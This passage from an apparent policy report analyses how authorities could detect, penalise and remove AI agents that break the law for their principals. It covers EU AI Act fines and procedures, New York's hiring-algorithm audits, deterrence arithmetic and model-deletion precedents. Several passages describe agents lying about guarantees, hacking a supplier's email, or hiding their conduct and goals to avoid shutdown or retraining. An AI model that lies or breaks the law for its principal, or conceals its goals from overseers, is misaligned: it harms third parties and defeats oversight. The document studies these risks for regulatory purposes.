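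Design documents can help show which company is at fault. A prompt that tells the agent never to miss a sales target is strong evidence against the software firm, and a training plan that rewarded closed deals without penalising lies is strong evidence against the model company. Internal test results matter most if the developer's duty is one of reasonable care, because they show what the company knew when it released the agent. But companies write these documents themselves, and may learn to word them carefully. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

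### Why causation is difficult

With one agent and one model, the authority can change one part at a time. It can run the same model with a neutral prompt, then the same prompt with another model, and see which change stops the lies. The results are harder to interpret when the two parts cause lies only in combination. For example, the model may lie only under pressure to meet a target, and the software firm's prompt may create that pressure. Replacing either part then stops the lies, so each company can truthfully say that its product works well with another company's.

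A breach is much harder to trace when more systems are involved. Suppose the purchasing agent asked another firm's credit agent about the guarantee, and it answered "guarantee expected". The wholesaler's sales agent then asked the purchasing agent to "confirm guarantee", and it did. The false statement developed over three messages between agents from three companies. Testing every combination of original and replacement parts takes eight sets of runs for three parts and 1,024 for ten. The authority may be unable to obtain all the parts, and one of the firms may have updated its agent since.

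Gardhouse and colleagues identify the same problem in incident reporting. Harm may come from the way a model, its tools and its setting interact, with no single point of failure, and different companies hold the data needed to find the cause. An authority would need the power to collect records from all of these companies at once, including those it does not suspect.

A legislature can spare the authority some of this work by making whoever offers an agent to the public strictly liable. The authority then has to prove only that the product as sold was not law-following, and the seller and the model company can argue afterwards about who was at fault. Under a duty of reasonable care, the authority must show what each developer did wrong, so it will need the combination tests or very revealing documents.

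### From suspicion to a decision

When the AI Office thinks it can prove a breach by a company that made both the model and the system, it must first send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it wants done. The company can reply and can see the case file, except for confidential material and internal documents. It can also offer commitments, such as retraining the agent and reporting test results for two years. The office can make these commitments binding and close the case without finding a breach. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitments or supplied misleading information.

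Commitments would be attractive under a law-following mandate because they could get an agent fixed while experts were still arguing about its disposition. But they would leave that argument unsettled, so the next authority would have no finding to build on. If the office decides that there was a breach, it must publish the main content of its decision. It can order the company to comply, fine it, or take the system off the market. The EU's Court of Justice can review the decision.

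### How much an authority actually detects

Some of the best evidence about detecting breaches comes from Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool.

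In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs has too little influence on hiring to be covered. The law leaves that judgment largely to the employer, so an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

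The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 is more damaging because it checked the city's own work. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among the same 32 companies in which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them.

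The auditors' 17 cases were potential violations, so the true gap may be smaller than 17 to one. But these breaches were about the easiest for an authority to look for, since much of the evidence should have been on a public website. A breach of a law-following mandate would usually leave no comparable public evidence. It is also unsurprising that there were few complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. Similarly, a wholesaler may never learn that an agent wrote the message it relied on. A mandate that depended on complaints would probably miss most breaches, and if companies could decide for themselves whether it covered them, the missed breaches would be hard to count.

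### Staff and pay

Covert purchases, thousands of test runs and searches through several companies' logs all need skilled people. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 140, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That met its target of 140, but the total includes people who promote AI research and its use.

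The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice recommended 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Uuk reports that the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 people at the end of September, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) puts the enforcement team at 36 and describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030. AI Founders expects the office to act mainly on complaints until it grows, the approach that failed in New York.

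METR employs about 30 people and studies little besides the risks of advanced agents. The AI Office has to cover much more with a team not much larger. National authorities will need experts too, and many were still deciding how to organize themselves when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote. A German draft law proposed 100 posts for the country's national authority.

Pay makes the gap hard to close. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical roles, using official pay scales for the public bodies and reported salaries for the AI companies.

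| Employer | Base pay per year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

No public body can match the companies' pay, but the best-paid technical staff in Brussels earn less than the lowest-paid in comparable British roles. Slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities also make recruitment there harder. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while it is unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power for large tests.

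The July amendment requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. It also lets the office recover the full cost of its enforcement work, including staff, from companies found to have broken the rules. That could eventually pay for some expensive investigations, but the office has to fund each one before it knows whether it will win.

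## Setting penalties that deter

Once an authority has proved a breach, it has to decide what the company should pay. The penalty should also influence companies that the authority will never investigate, by making them expect to lose more from a breach than they would gain. Economists describe this with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Let G be a company's gain from a breach, F the penalty, and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. The penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

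p × F > G

A firm with a turnover of €2 billion might gain €20 million from an agent that breaks a rule. If the law caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €60 million, and the authority catches 5% of such breaches, the expected fine is €3 million and the firm can expect to come out €17 million ahead. A €60 million fine would deter the firm only if the chance of paying it exceeded one in three. If detection stayed at 5%, the fine would have to exceed €400 million, a fifth of the firm's turnover. An AI henchman can do this calculation for its principal, much as the agents in the procurement experiments did when they knew the size of the fine.

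The 5% chance is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one, since New York City's regulator found one potential breach where auditors found at least 17. Even an authority that detects 20% of breaches makes only 5% of offenders pay if it proves half of those breaches and collects half of the fines. Delay also weakens the fine. If the firm pays five years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, €60 million is equivalent to about €37 million today, and the chance of paying would have to exceed one half to deter it.

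Other costs also help deter the firm, which may have to pay damages and legal fees and may lose customers who dislike fraud. Its gain from breaking the law may be smaller than it looks, because the gain should be measured against the profit from a law-following agent. Many managers also obey the law without calculating whether breaking it would be profitable.

### Maximum fines today

The EU's fines are in Chapter XII of the AI Act. Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, the maximum fine is normally the higher of the two.

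| Law | Conduct | Maximum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Breach of the duties of providers, deployers and others, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | In force, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | False, incomplete or misleading information given to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | In force |
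| EU AI Act, Article 101 | A model provider breaks the rules, misinforms the Commission, refuses access or ignores a required measure | €15 million or 3% | In force |
| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements about risk, unreported incidents, or failure to follow the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

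No fine under these provisions appears to have become public by early December 2026. When Mätzler wrote about the AI Office's enforcement on 2 December, the subject was still its first requests for information.

The EU's top tier of fines now covers the ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent, the existing rule most like a law-following mandate. For the firm in the example, 7% of turnover is €140 million, so a one in seven chance of paying that fine would be enough to deter. Under the 3% tier, the chance would have to be one in three to deter the same breach.

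Under the current text of *Article 101*, published by the European Commission, the Commission can fine model providers only for intentional or negligent conduct. It must take account of any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also requires it to allow at least 21 days for a reply to its preliminary findings.

Article 99 sets much lower limits for small and medium-sized companies, whose maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. If the software firm in the fraud example had a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine in the 3% tier would be €150,000. With a 5% chance of paying, its expected fine would be €7,500, which may be less than the cost of testing the agent properly. The July amendment, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), extends the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger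 companies, except for prohibited uses.

The American maximum penalties are low for the companies they cover. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the RAISE Act's penalties, which legislators cut from $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of revenue. That may be enough to make a company publish a safety plan, because anyone can see when the plan is missing and writing one costs little. It is a much weaker deterrent against publishing a good plan and secretly ignoring it. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less.

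Colorado's 60-day period for correcting violations weakens deterrence further, because a company that expects to fix a violation within that time has little reason to do so before it receives notice.

### Daily penalties and the return of profits

Daily penalties work best once the authority knows about the breach and wants it to stop. Under the amended EU Act, the AI Office can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses an inspection, ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment. For the firm in the example, the maximum is about €274,000 a day. If the agent earns its €20 million evenly over a year, it makes about €55,000 a day, so the maximum penalty is about five times what the agent brings in. The firm is also almost certain to pay, since the authority has already found it.

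The EU's daily penalties start only on a date set in the decision imposing them, so they don't offset profits made before then. They also cover only systems the AI Office supervises. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties for model providers but gives no rate or grounds.

A penalty that runs from the first day of a breach would deter more, because a company would owe more the longer it hid the breach. A pending US Senate bill might work this way. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the bill on 24 September, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum, a year-long violation would cost about $91 million. New York law already allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day for companies that run AI companions (New York State Senate, *Section 1703*).

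An authority can also make a company hand over its profits from a breach. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on addictive social-media feeds, lets the attorney general seek this, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1508* shows. Returning profits cannot deter a calculating company by itself, since a company that might get caught loses only what it gained and one that escapes keeps everything. Added to a fine, it helps. The condition becomes

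p × (F + G) > G

If the example firm must return its profits as well as pay the fine, the chance of paying needed to deter it falls from one in three to one in four. The difference is larger for very profitable breaches. If the firm had gained €100 million, a €60 million fine would not deter it even if the authority caught every offender, but a fine plus the return of profits could. However, the profits from a breach can be hard to measure. A retailer can count the goods that its agent obtained with a forged guarantee, but a model company would struggle to say how much of its revenue came from customers who liked that the model would lie for them.

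### Managers and false filings

A fine on a company may hardly affect the manager who approved the breach. If a successful agent earns the manager a bonus this year and the fine arrives four years later, the manager may have left the company by then. Personal liability can correct this, but only if the authority can tell who made the decision, which can be hard because many people shape an agent. A statute could avoid this problem by requiring each company to name a responsible manager in advance.

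Britain's Online Safety Act uses personal liability fairly narrowly, to enforce the regulator's demands for information. A senior manager whom the company names in response to such a demand commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches of it. This is much easier to prove than a bad decision about safety, so a law-following mandate could start with a similar offence. The mandate should also bar companies from reimbursing their managers' fines.

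Criminal penalties for false registration have a similar advantage, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the agent is a henchman. To convict a manager who registered a failed test as a pass, they need the test result, the register entry and evidence that the manager knew about both. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. That law would cover false entries in a federal register of agents if Congress created one. Because the crime requires knowledge, a manager might avoid reading the test results. Legislators could respond by requiring managers to make reasonable inquiries before certifying each entry.

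The EU Act punishes some lies too lightly. The example firm could face a €60 million fine for a breach involving an AI system, but only €20 million for a misleading answer about it. If a truthful answer would certainly lead to the full €60 million fine, and an exposed lie would lead to both fines, the firm does better by lying when the lie has more than a one in four chance of working. For model providers, the fine for a misleading answer can be as large as the fine for the breach. If the Commission can impose both maximums, the lie would need more than a one in two chance of working.

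### Contracts that the other side can cancel

Fines normally go to the public purse, not to victims. Fines that the AI Office imposes over the AI systems it supervises, for example, go into the EU budget. The wholesaler that shipped goods on a false guarantee would therefore probably get nothing from a fine. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a remedy that victims could use themselves, which is to let a person cancel a disadvantageous contract that an AI henchman induced them to sign.

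American law already allows something close to this. A party can cancel a contract if it was induced to agree by a fraudulent or material misrepresentation and was justified in relying on it. The wholesaler could probably cancel on that basis, because the agent's statement about the bank was false and important. The new rule would add more when the agent makes no false statement. An agent might break into a supplier's email, learn the lowest price the supplier would accept, and offer that. The supplier would have to prove that the agent was a henchman, which is expensive, but a legislature could help by presuming it whenever the agent broke the law to get the deal.

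Letting sellers cancel a contract when the buyer's AI agent broke the law takes away the gain from the violation, and sellers have their own reasons to look for violations. Cancellation works best before anyone has performed the contract, or while the buyer still has the goods. It does little for a seller if the goods are gone and the buyer is bankrupt, and nothing if the seller never learns what the agent did. Some sellers would also abuse the right, for example by searching the agent's messages for a pretext to cancel if prices rose after the sale. The right should probably expire soon after the seller discovers the illegal conduct, and apply only if that conduct affected the deal.

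O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, when a developer has recklessly failed to make its agent law-following. In principle, a court could raise these damages to make up for offenders who escape. If one offender in 20 pays and the gain equals the harm, total damages must exceed 20 times the harm to deter. American courts could rarely award that much, because the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Total damages are therefore unlikely to exceed about ten times the harm, which deters only if more than about one offender in ten pays.

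Cancellation may be most useful against governments. Fining a public agency mostly moves public money from one account to another, but a court can void an unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts set aside regulatory directives that came from a henchman, much as American courts already do with arbitrary agency decisions. Congress could also let people harmed by the federal government's henchmen sue the government directly, without the immunities that block many similar claims about human officials.

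### Sanctions on the agent itself

All these penalties fall on people and organisations. *Superintelligence and Law* considers sanctions on agents that break the law, including disabling or deregistering them, barring them from certain activities, taking their assets, and modifying or destroying them. Such sanctions can incapacitate an agent so that it cannot repeat the offence, which requires only control over the agent. They can also deter an agent, so that it obeys to avoid the sanction, but this depends on the agent's goals as well.

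| Sanction | How it incapacitates | What the agent must care about to be deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling or destroying | Stops the copies that the authority reaches | Continuing to run |
| Deregistering | Cuts the agent off from businesses that check the register | Being able to trade |
| Taking assets | Leaves less money for computing power and tools | Money, and it must have some |
| Modifying | Removes the lawless behaviour, if retraining works | Keeping its present goals |

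The article gives three reasons for doubt. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. Agents that are more capable than people may be impossible to disable. Even without these two problems, nobody knows whether the threat would change an agent's behavior, because its motives may differ from those of a person or a company. Some of the scholars it cites are more optimistic about deterring AI systems.

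The last doubt is the most serious for deterrence. An agent that does not mind being shut down has no reason to fear it, and one that does mind might hide its conduct instead of obeying. The threat of retraining likewise gives an agent that wants to keep its goals a reason to conceal them. In the procurement experiments, some agents did respond to penalties, but they were weighing a loss to their principal, and some chose to accept it.

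For now, it seems safer to expect these sanctions only to incapacitate agents, and to aim deterrence at the owners. Incapacitating an agent often deters its owner too. A company that loses an agent worth €20 million a year has a good reason to prevent the next breach, and the cap on fines does not limit that loss.

The article's alternative is an agent that accepts law as binding. It borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as legally possible. The AI might find loopholes that no human notices, so nobody could punish it for using them. But researchers do not yet know how to build an agent that reliably accepts the law as binding.

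### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than its assets to a fine, however large the fine is. A start-up with €1 million in assets and a 5% chance of having to pay has an expected loss of at most €50,000, whether the fine is €2 million or €2 billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", and O'Keefe and colleagues cite Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis of the problem.

EU law makes deterrence somewhat harder by requiring member countries to consider the economic viability of small firms when they set penalties. This is fair to honest start-ups, but it also gives careless ones less reason to fear a penalty.

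A surety bond, compulsory insurance or a court's decision to pierce the corporate veil can sometimes let an authority collect a penalty from someone able to pay it. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* describes a veil-piercing clause in the RAISE Act for companies that structure themselves in bad faith, but the current penalty section does not contain it. The EU may be better placed, because its Court of Justice has held in data-protection cases that an authority calculates the maximum fine from the turnover of the whole corporate group. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, moving an agent business into a small subsidiary would not lower the maximum, though the authority would still need a way to collect from the parent.

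If none of this works, larger fines will not help. Holding managers personally liable might help, and so would testing the agent before a company with few assets can sell it.

### Penalties that are too high

Authorities will sometimes punish innocent companies, and a fine large enough to make up for poor detection makes those mistakes very costly. Suppose the law imposed the €400 million fine from the first example, and a firm with a law-following agent had a 1% chance of being wrongly fined. Its expected loss would be €4 million, so if the agent earned €3 million in profit, the firm would do better to withdraw it. Other developers might keep their agents on the market but make them refuse any request close to the legal limit, including many lawful ones.

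The best response is to catch more offenders and fine each one less. If the chance of paying rose from 5% to 50%, the fine needed to offset a €20 million gain would fall from €400 million to €40 million. Matching fines to the detection rate will matter more if authorities use AI to look for breaches. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that agents working at great speed could discover and penalise even the most minor offences. Penalties set on the assumption that most offenders escape would then be far too harsh, so a statute should provide for regular review of its penalties.

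Penalties also need to rise with the seriousness of the breach, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1970. If every breach brings the maximum fine, a company that has committed a small breach loses nothing more by committing a large one. A law-following mandate should reserve its heaviest penalties for agents with a proven disposition to break the law and for companies that knew about that disposition. An occasional mistake by a law-following agent might require only compensation and a correction.

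### Penalties that discourage reporting

A company that discovers its own breach must decide whether to tell the authority. If an exposed company pays the €60 million fine and returns its €20 million profit, it loses €80 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, staying silent therefore costs an expected €4 million. The authority could offer to waive the fine for companies that come forward, as EU competition authorities do for the first cartel member to confess. But the company would still have to return its €20 million profit, far more than the expected cost of silence, so it would stay silent.

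Letting a company that confesses keep its profit would encourage confession, but it would also let companies break the rules, make their money and then report themselves. Whistleblower rewards may work better, because they raise the chance of discovery. If that chance reaches 50%, a company that stays silent can expect to lose €40 million, and the waiver becomes attractive. Reporting early also helps, since a company that reports in the first week has little profit to return.

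Existing AI laws encourage reporting only modestly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise companies that fail to report certain incidents. Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own breach, but it doesn't specify a reduction, so a company's lawyers cannot predict how much reporting would lower the penalty.

American aviation has a clearer rule, under which pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. Their reports go to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for agents could protect developers who promptly report an isolated mistake, but not those who knew they were selling an agent that would break the law for its users.

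## Taking a noncompliant system off the market

A company can pay a fine and go on selling the same agent. To prevent further harm, an authority has to change what the agent does or stop people from using it. Product-safety law has long provided orders for this purpose, and the EU AI Act adopts them. But legislators designed these orders for physical goods like toasters, which shops can take off their shelves and customers can return. An agent may run on its developer's computers, inside a customer's software, or on the machine of someone who downloaded it, and the same order has different effects in each case.

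### From correction to deletion

The mildest order requires the company to correct the fault. If a purchasing agent invents bank guarantees, its makers might retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, or add a check that compares statements about credit with the retailer's files. A restriction leaves the agent on the market but bars a particular function or use, such as negotiating credit. A suspension stops the agent temporarily while the authority investigates or the company repairs it.

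*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawal and recall. Withdrawing a system means keeping it off the market while it is still in the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Deletion goes furthest because it destroys the model, so the company cannot bring it back or build its next product on it.

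| Measure | Runs on the developer's computers | Built into a customer's software | Already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The developer updates it for everyone at once | The customer tests and installs a new version, or adapts to a changed model | The developer publishes a new version, which holders may ignore |
| Restriction | The developer turns off a tool or refuses certain requests | The customer removes the tool or permission | The developer can change the licence and instructions, but not the copy |
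| Suspension | The developer stops answering requests | The supplier cuts off the model, or the customer switches the agent off | Works only if the copy regularly checks in with the developer |
| Withdrawal | No new customers | No new sales or installations | Download sites take the files down |
| Recall | Existing customers lose access too | Every customer disables or removes the agent | Each holder has to disable it |
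| Deletion | The developer erases the weights and backups | Customers erase any copies they hold | Each holder has to erase the weights |

An agent that runs on the developer's computers is the easiest to change, but withdrawal is then harder to distinguish from recall, because the definitions do not make clear whether answering an existing customer's next request counts as new supply. An order should therefore specify whether existing customers keep their access.

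When an agent is part of a customer's software, an order against one company can disrupt another. The software firm in the fraud example runs its agent on another company's model. If the model company switches off the faulty version, the agent stops working at every retailer, even if the software firm has no replacement. If the model company substitutes a corrected version, the agent may behave in ways the software firm has never tested. The authority should give both companies the same timetable. The authority can stop further distribution of downloadable copies but cannot count on recalling those people already have.

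Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks will always work for agents. Somebody has to define the triggers for a stop in advance, which is difficult if the agent works in unfamiliar situations, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. A purchasing agent, for example, cannot unsend orders. A suspension order should specify what happens to unfinished work, for instance by requiring a named employee to take over open orders the same day.

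### The EU procedure for AI systems

The AI Act places the first duty on the provider. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will stay outside them until their design changes significantly. This gives the provider of an older hiring agent a reason to avoid a thorough repair, which could bring the whole agent under those rules.

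National authorities already have their own procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 79* page describes:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. The company must deal with every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those in other countries.
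3. If the company does not do enough, the authority takes provisional measures in its own country. It can ban or restrict the system, withdraw it or recall it, and must notify the Commission and the other member countries.
4. The others have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must take appropriate restrictive measures too.
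5. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice.

If the Commission upholds the measure, every member country must restrict the system. If it does not, the first country must lift its measure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 81*. One country can therefore act while the others are still arguing, but a company could lose a national market for months because of a measure the Commission later rejects.

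This would do little about the purchasing agent. The procedure covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it is debatable whether a wholesaler's unpaid invoice counts. Even if it does, the authority can order a correction under Article 79 only if the agent breaks the Act, and the Act does not require an agent that buys stock to tell the truth about guarantees. A law-following mandate would need to make a disposition to break the law sufficient grounds for removal.

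A mandate could copy the easier route in Article 83 of the EU AI Act, which covers paperwork failures by providers of high-risk systems, such as a missing declaration of conformity, registration or technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, the authority sets a deadline for fixing the problem and, if it persists, restricts, bans, recalls or withdraws the system. If a mandate required every agent to have a current test report, an authority could stop the sale of any agent that lacked one without having to prove that the agent was a henchman.

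The AI Office must notify the relevant national authority before it bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system in that country. Its powers include those in the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lists destroying a product or making it inoperable among the possible corrective actions. An authority could try to use that provision to have a model deleted, though nobody seems to have tested whether it extends that far.

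### The Commission's powers over models

General-purpose models have a separate procedure. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties on documentation and on appointing an EU representative. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU, it can ask the provider to take steps to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores one of these requests faces a fine.

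Oddly, the Act requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk, but not before it can demand that the model be removed. The Commission would still have to act proportionately, so it could hardly remove a popular model over a missing document. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve. It might mean ending access through the developer's own service, or contacting every company that has built the model into a product.

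Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider of a systemic-risk model can then offer binding commitments, as providers of AI systems can. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires national authorities to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but leaves the response to the Commission's discretion if a model caused the incident.

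The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. Since August, its implementing regulation has allowed interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. This power would suit a case where early tests suggest that a new model will help users commit serious crimes.

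### Cutting off access through intermediaries

If a provider ignores an order, an authority may be able to go to the companies that connect the provider to its customers. Most commercial agents reach their model through an API, often through a cloud company, a reseller or an app store. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Market Surveillance Regulation as letting authorities ask online service providers or other third parties to restrict access to the APIs people use to reach AI systems. The regulation itself refers to an "online interface", and allows this step only if the risk is serious and there is no other effective way to remove it.

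The choice of intermediary determines how much lawful activity the order interrupts. A reseller can often cut off one version of one model for customers in one country. An internet provider may only be able to block a whole web address, which would also stop law-following agents that use the same service. Determined users may still get around the block by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. An authority should start with the company that can target the noncompliant system most narrowly, and give it the exact model version and address to block.

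### What authorities have done so far

No authority has yet removed an agent for being willing to break the law. The closest cases concern personal data and sexual images.

| Case | Measure | Legal basis | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 30 March 2023 | Temporary limit on processing Italian users' data | EU data-protection law, Article 58 | New safeguards; service returned on 28 April |
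| Grok in Indonesia, 10 January 2026 | National block | 2020 regulation on online services | Written commitments; conditional return on 1 February |
| Grok in Malaysia, 11 January 2026 | National block | Communications law | New safeguards; access returned on 23 January |
| Everalbum in the US, 2021 | Deletion of facial-recognition models | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices (FTC Act, section 5) | Nothing; deletion is permanent |
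| Rite Aid in the US, December 2023 | Deletion of images and derived models; five-year ban on facial recognition for security | FTC Act, section 5, and an earlier order | Ban expires, but later use must meet conditions |

Italy's data-protection authority objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data, had told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. The order concerned data processing, but OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout Italy. On 11 April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order, including a clearer notice, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check when the service resumed. It gave OpenAI until September to introduce a full age-verification system. This was a sensible way to end a suspension, because OpenAI knew what it had to do and could resume service before the slowest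 task, the full age-verification system, was finished. Italy issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

In early 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after it produced sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. The blocks pressured xAI and X, the social network that carries Grok, into tightening the image tools within days. They were less effective at preventing access, because users could get around them with a VPN. All three countries relied largely on the companies' promises and new safeguards when they restored access. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that updates to Grok's image-editing tools had opened a loophole that let people generate obscene images. An authority therefore needs to check later versions of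 a system too.

In the United States, the FTC has made companies delete models and algorithms mainly to stop them from keeping what they built with improperly obtained data. Everalbum ran a photo app that misled users about its use of facial recognition, and a settlement required the company to destroy models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its models and tell outside companies to delete theirs.

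These orders show that a regulator can get a company to delete a model, but their reasoning does not fully apply to a law-following mandate, because a developer can train a henchman entirely on lawful data. The fault may lie in how the developer rewarded the henchman, which more training might correct. Deletion can also destroy evidence that other victims need, and it does not stop the developer from using the same methods again. A mandate should probably reserve deletion for models that nobody can make safe, and require the authority or a court to keep a secure copy until all related cases are over.

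### The first days of the EU's "nudification" ban

The EU adopted its ban on non-consensual sexual images after the outcry over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December, and by 5 December no measure taken under it appears to have been made public.

That is unsurprising, given the procedure. Even if a national authority had found a breach on the first day, a provider given the full 15 working days would have until about 23 December to fix it. If the authority then took its own measure, other countries could object until late January. While the ban was still being negotiated, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* warned that enforcement powers were missing and that national authorities would have to coordinate with the AI Office. The AI Office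 would handle Grok, since xAI makes both the model and the system, while a national authority would normally handle an independent app built on another company's model.

The ban treats two kinds of system differently, which should affect the remedy. An app made to undress people in photos breaks the ban by design, so the obvious remedy is to withdraw it and, where possible, recall it. For a general image generator, the authority must show that forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, that users can get them without significant technical changes, and that the safeguards are inadequate. The Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They add that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the general ability to make images. A company with a general tool can therefore usually comply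 by adding safeguards, and the authority can check them by repeating the same kinds of request.

To check whether a system still makes illegal images, a tester may have to try to make some. The Parliament and Council say that such testing can be legitimate if national law provides a defence for it. Under a law-following mandate, someone testing whether an agent will commit fraud or break into a computer would likewise need legal permission and a setting where no real victim can be harmed.

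### How much to remove

One fault rarely justifies removing a general-purpose model that thousands of products use. If the fault comes from the software firm's prompt, the authority should act against that firm's agent and leave the model alone. If the model invents guarantees in many companies' products, the authority might bar it from credit negotiations until the developer fixes the fault. Withdrawal makes sense if the developer refuses to act or cannot fix the fault, or if a single failure could cause very serious harm.

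This reasoning is less convincing once the authority has proved that the model is a henchman. An image generator that lacks one filter has a fairly narrow problem, but a model that lies about guarantees because lying helps its principal may also hide safety records or bribe an official when that helps. Barring it from credit negotiations would stop the misconduct that the authority happened to find but leave the model's disposition unchanged. The case for suspending the whole model is therefore much stronger, though the authority should have evidence from several kinds of task before drawing such a broad conclusion.

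Much of the disruption from removing an agent will fall on the businesses that depend on it. When Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. They also found more use of tools for bypassing the block. The quick recovery is reassuring, but people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT. A company that has replaced its purchasing staff with an agent in 2026 would find it much harder to go back.

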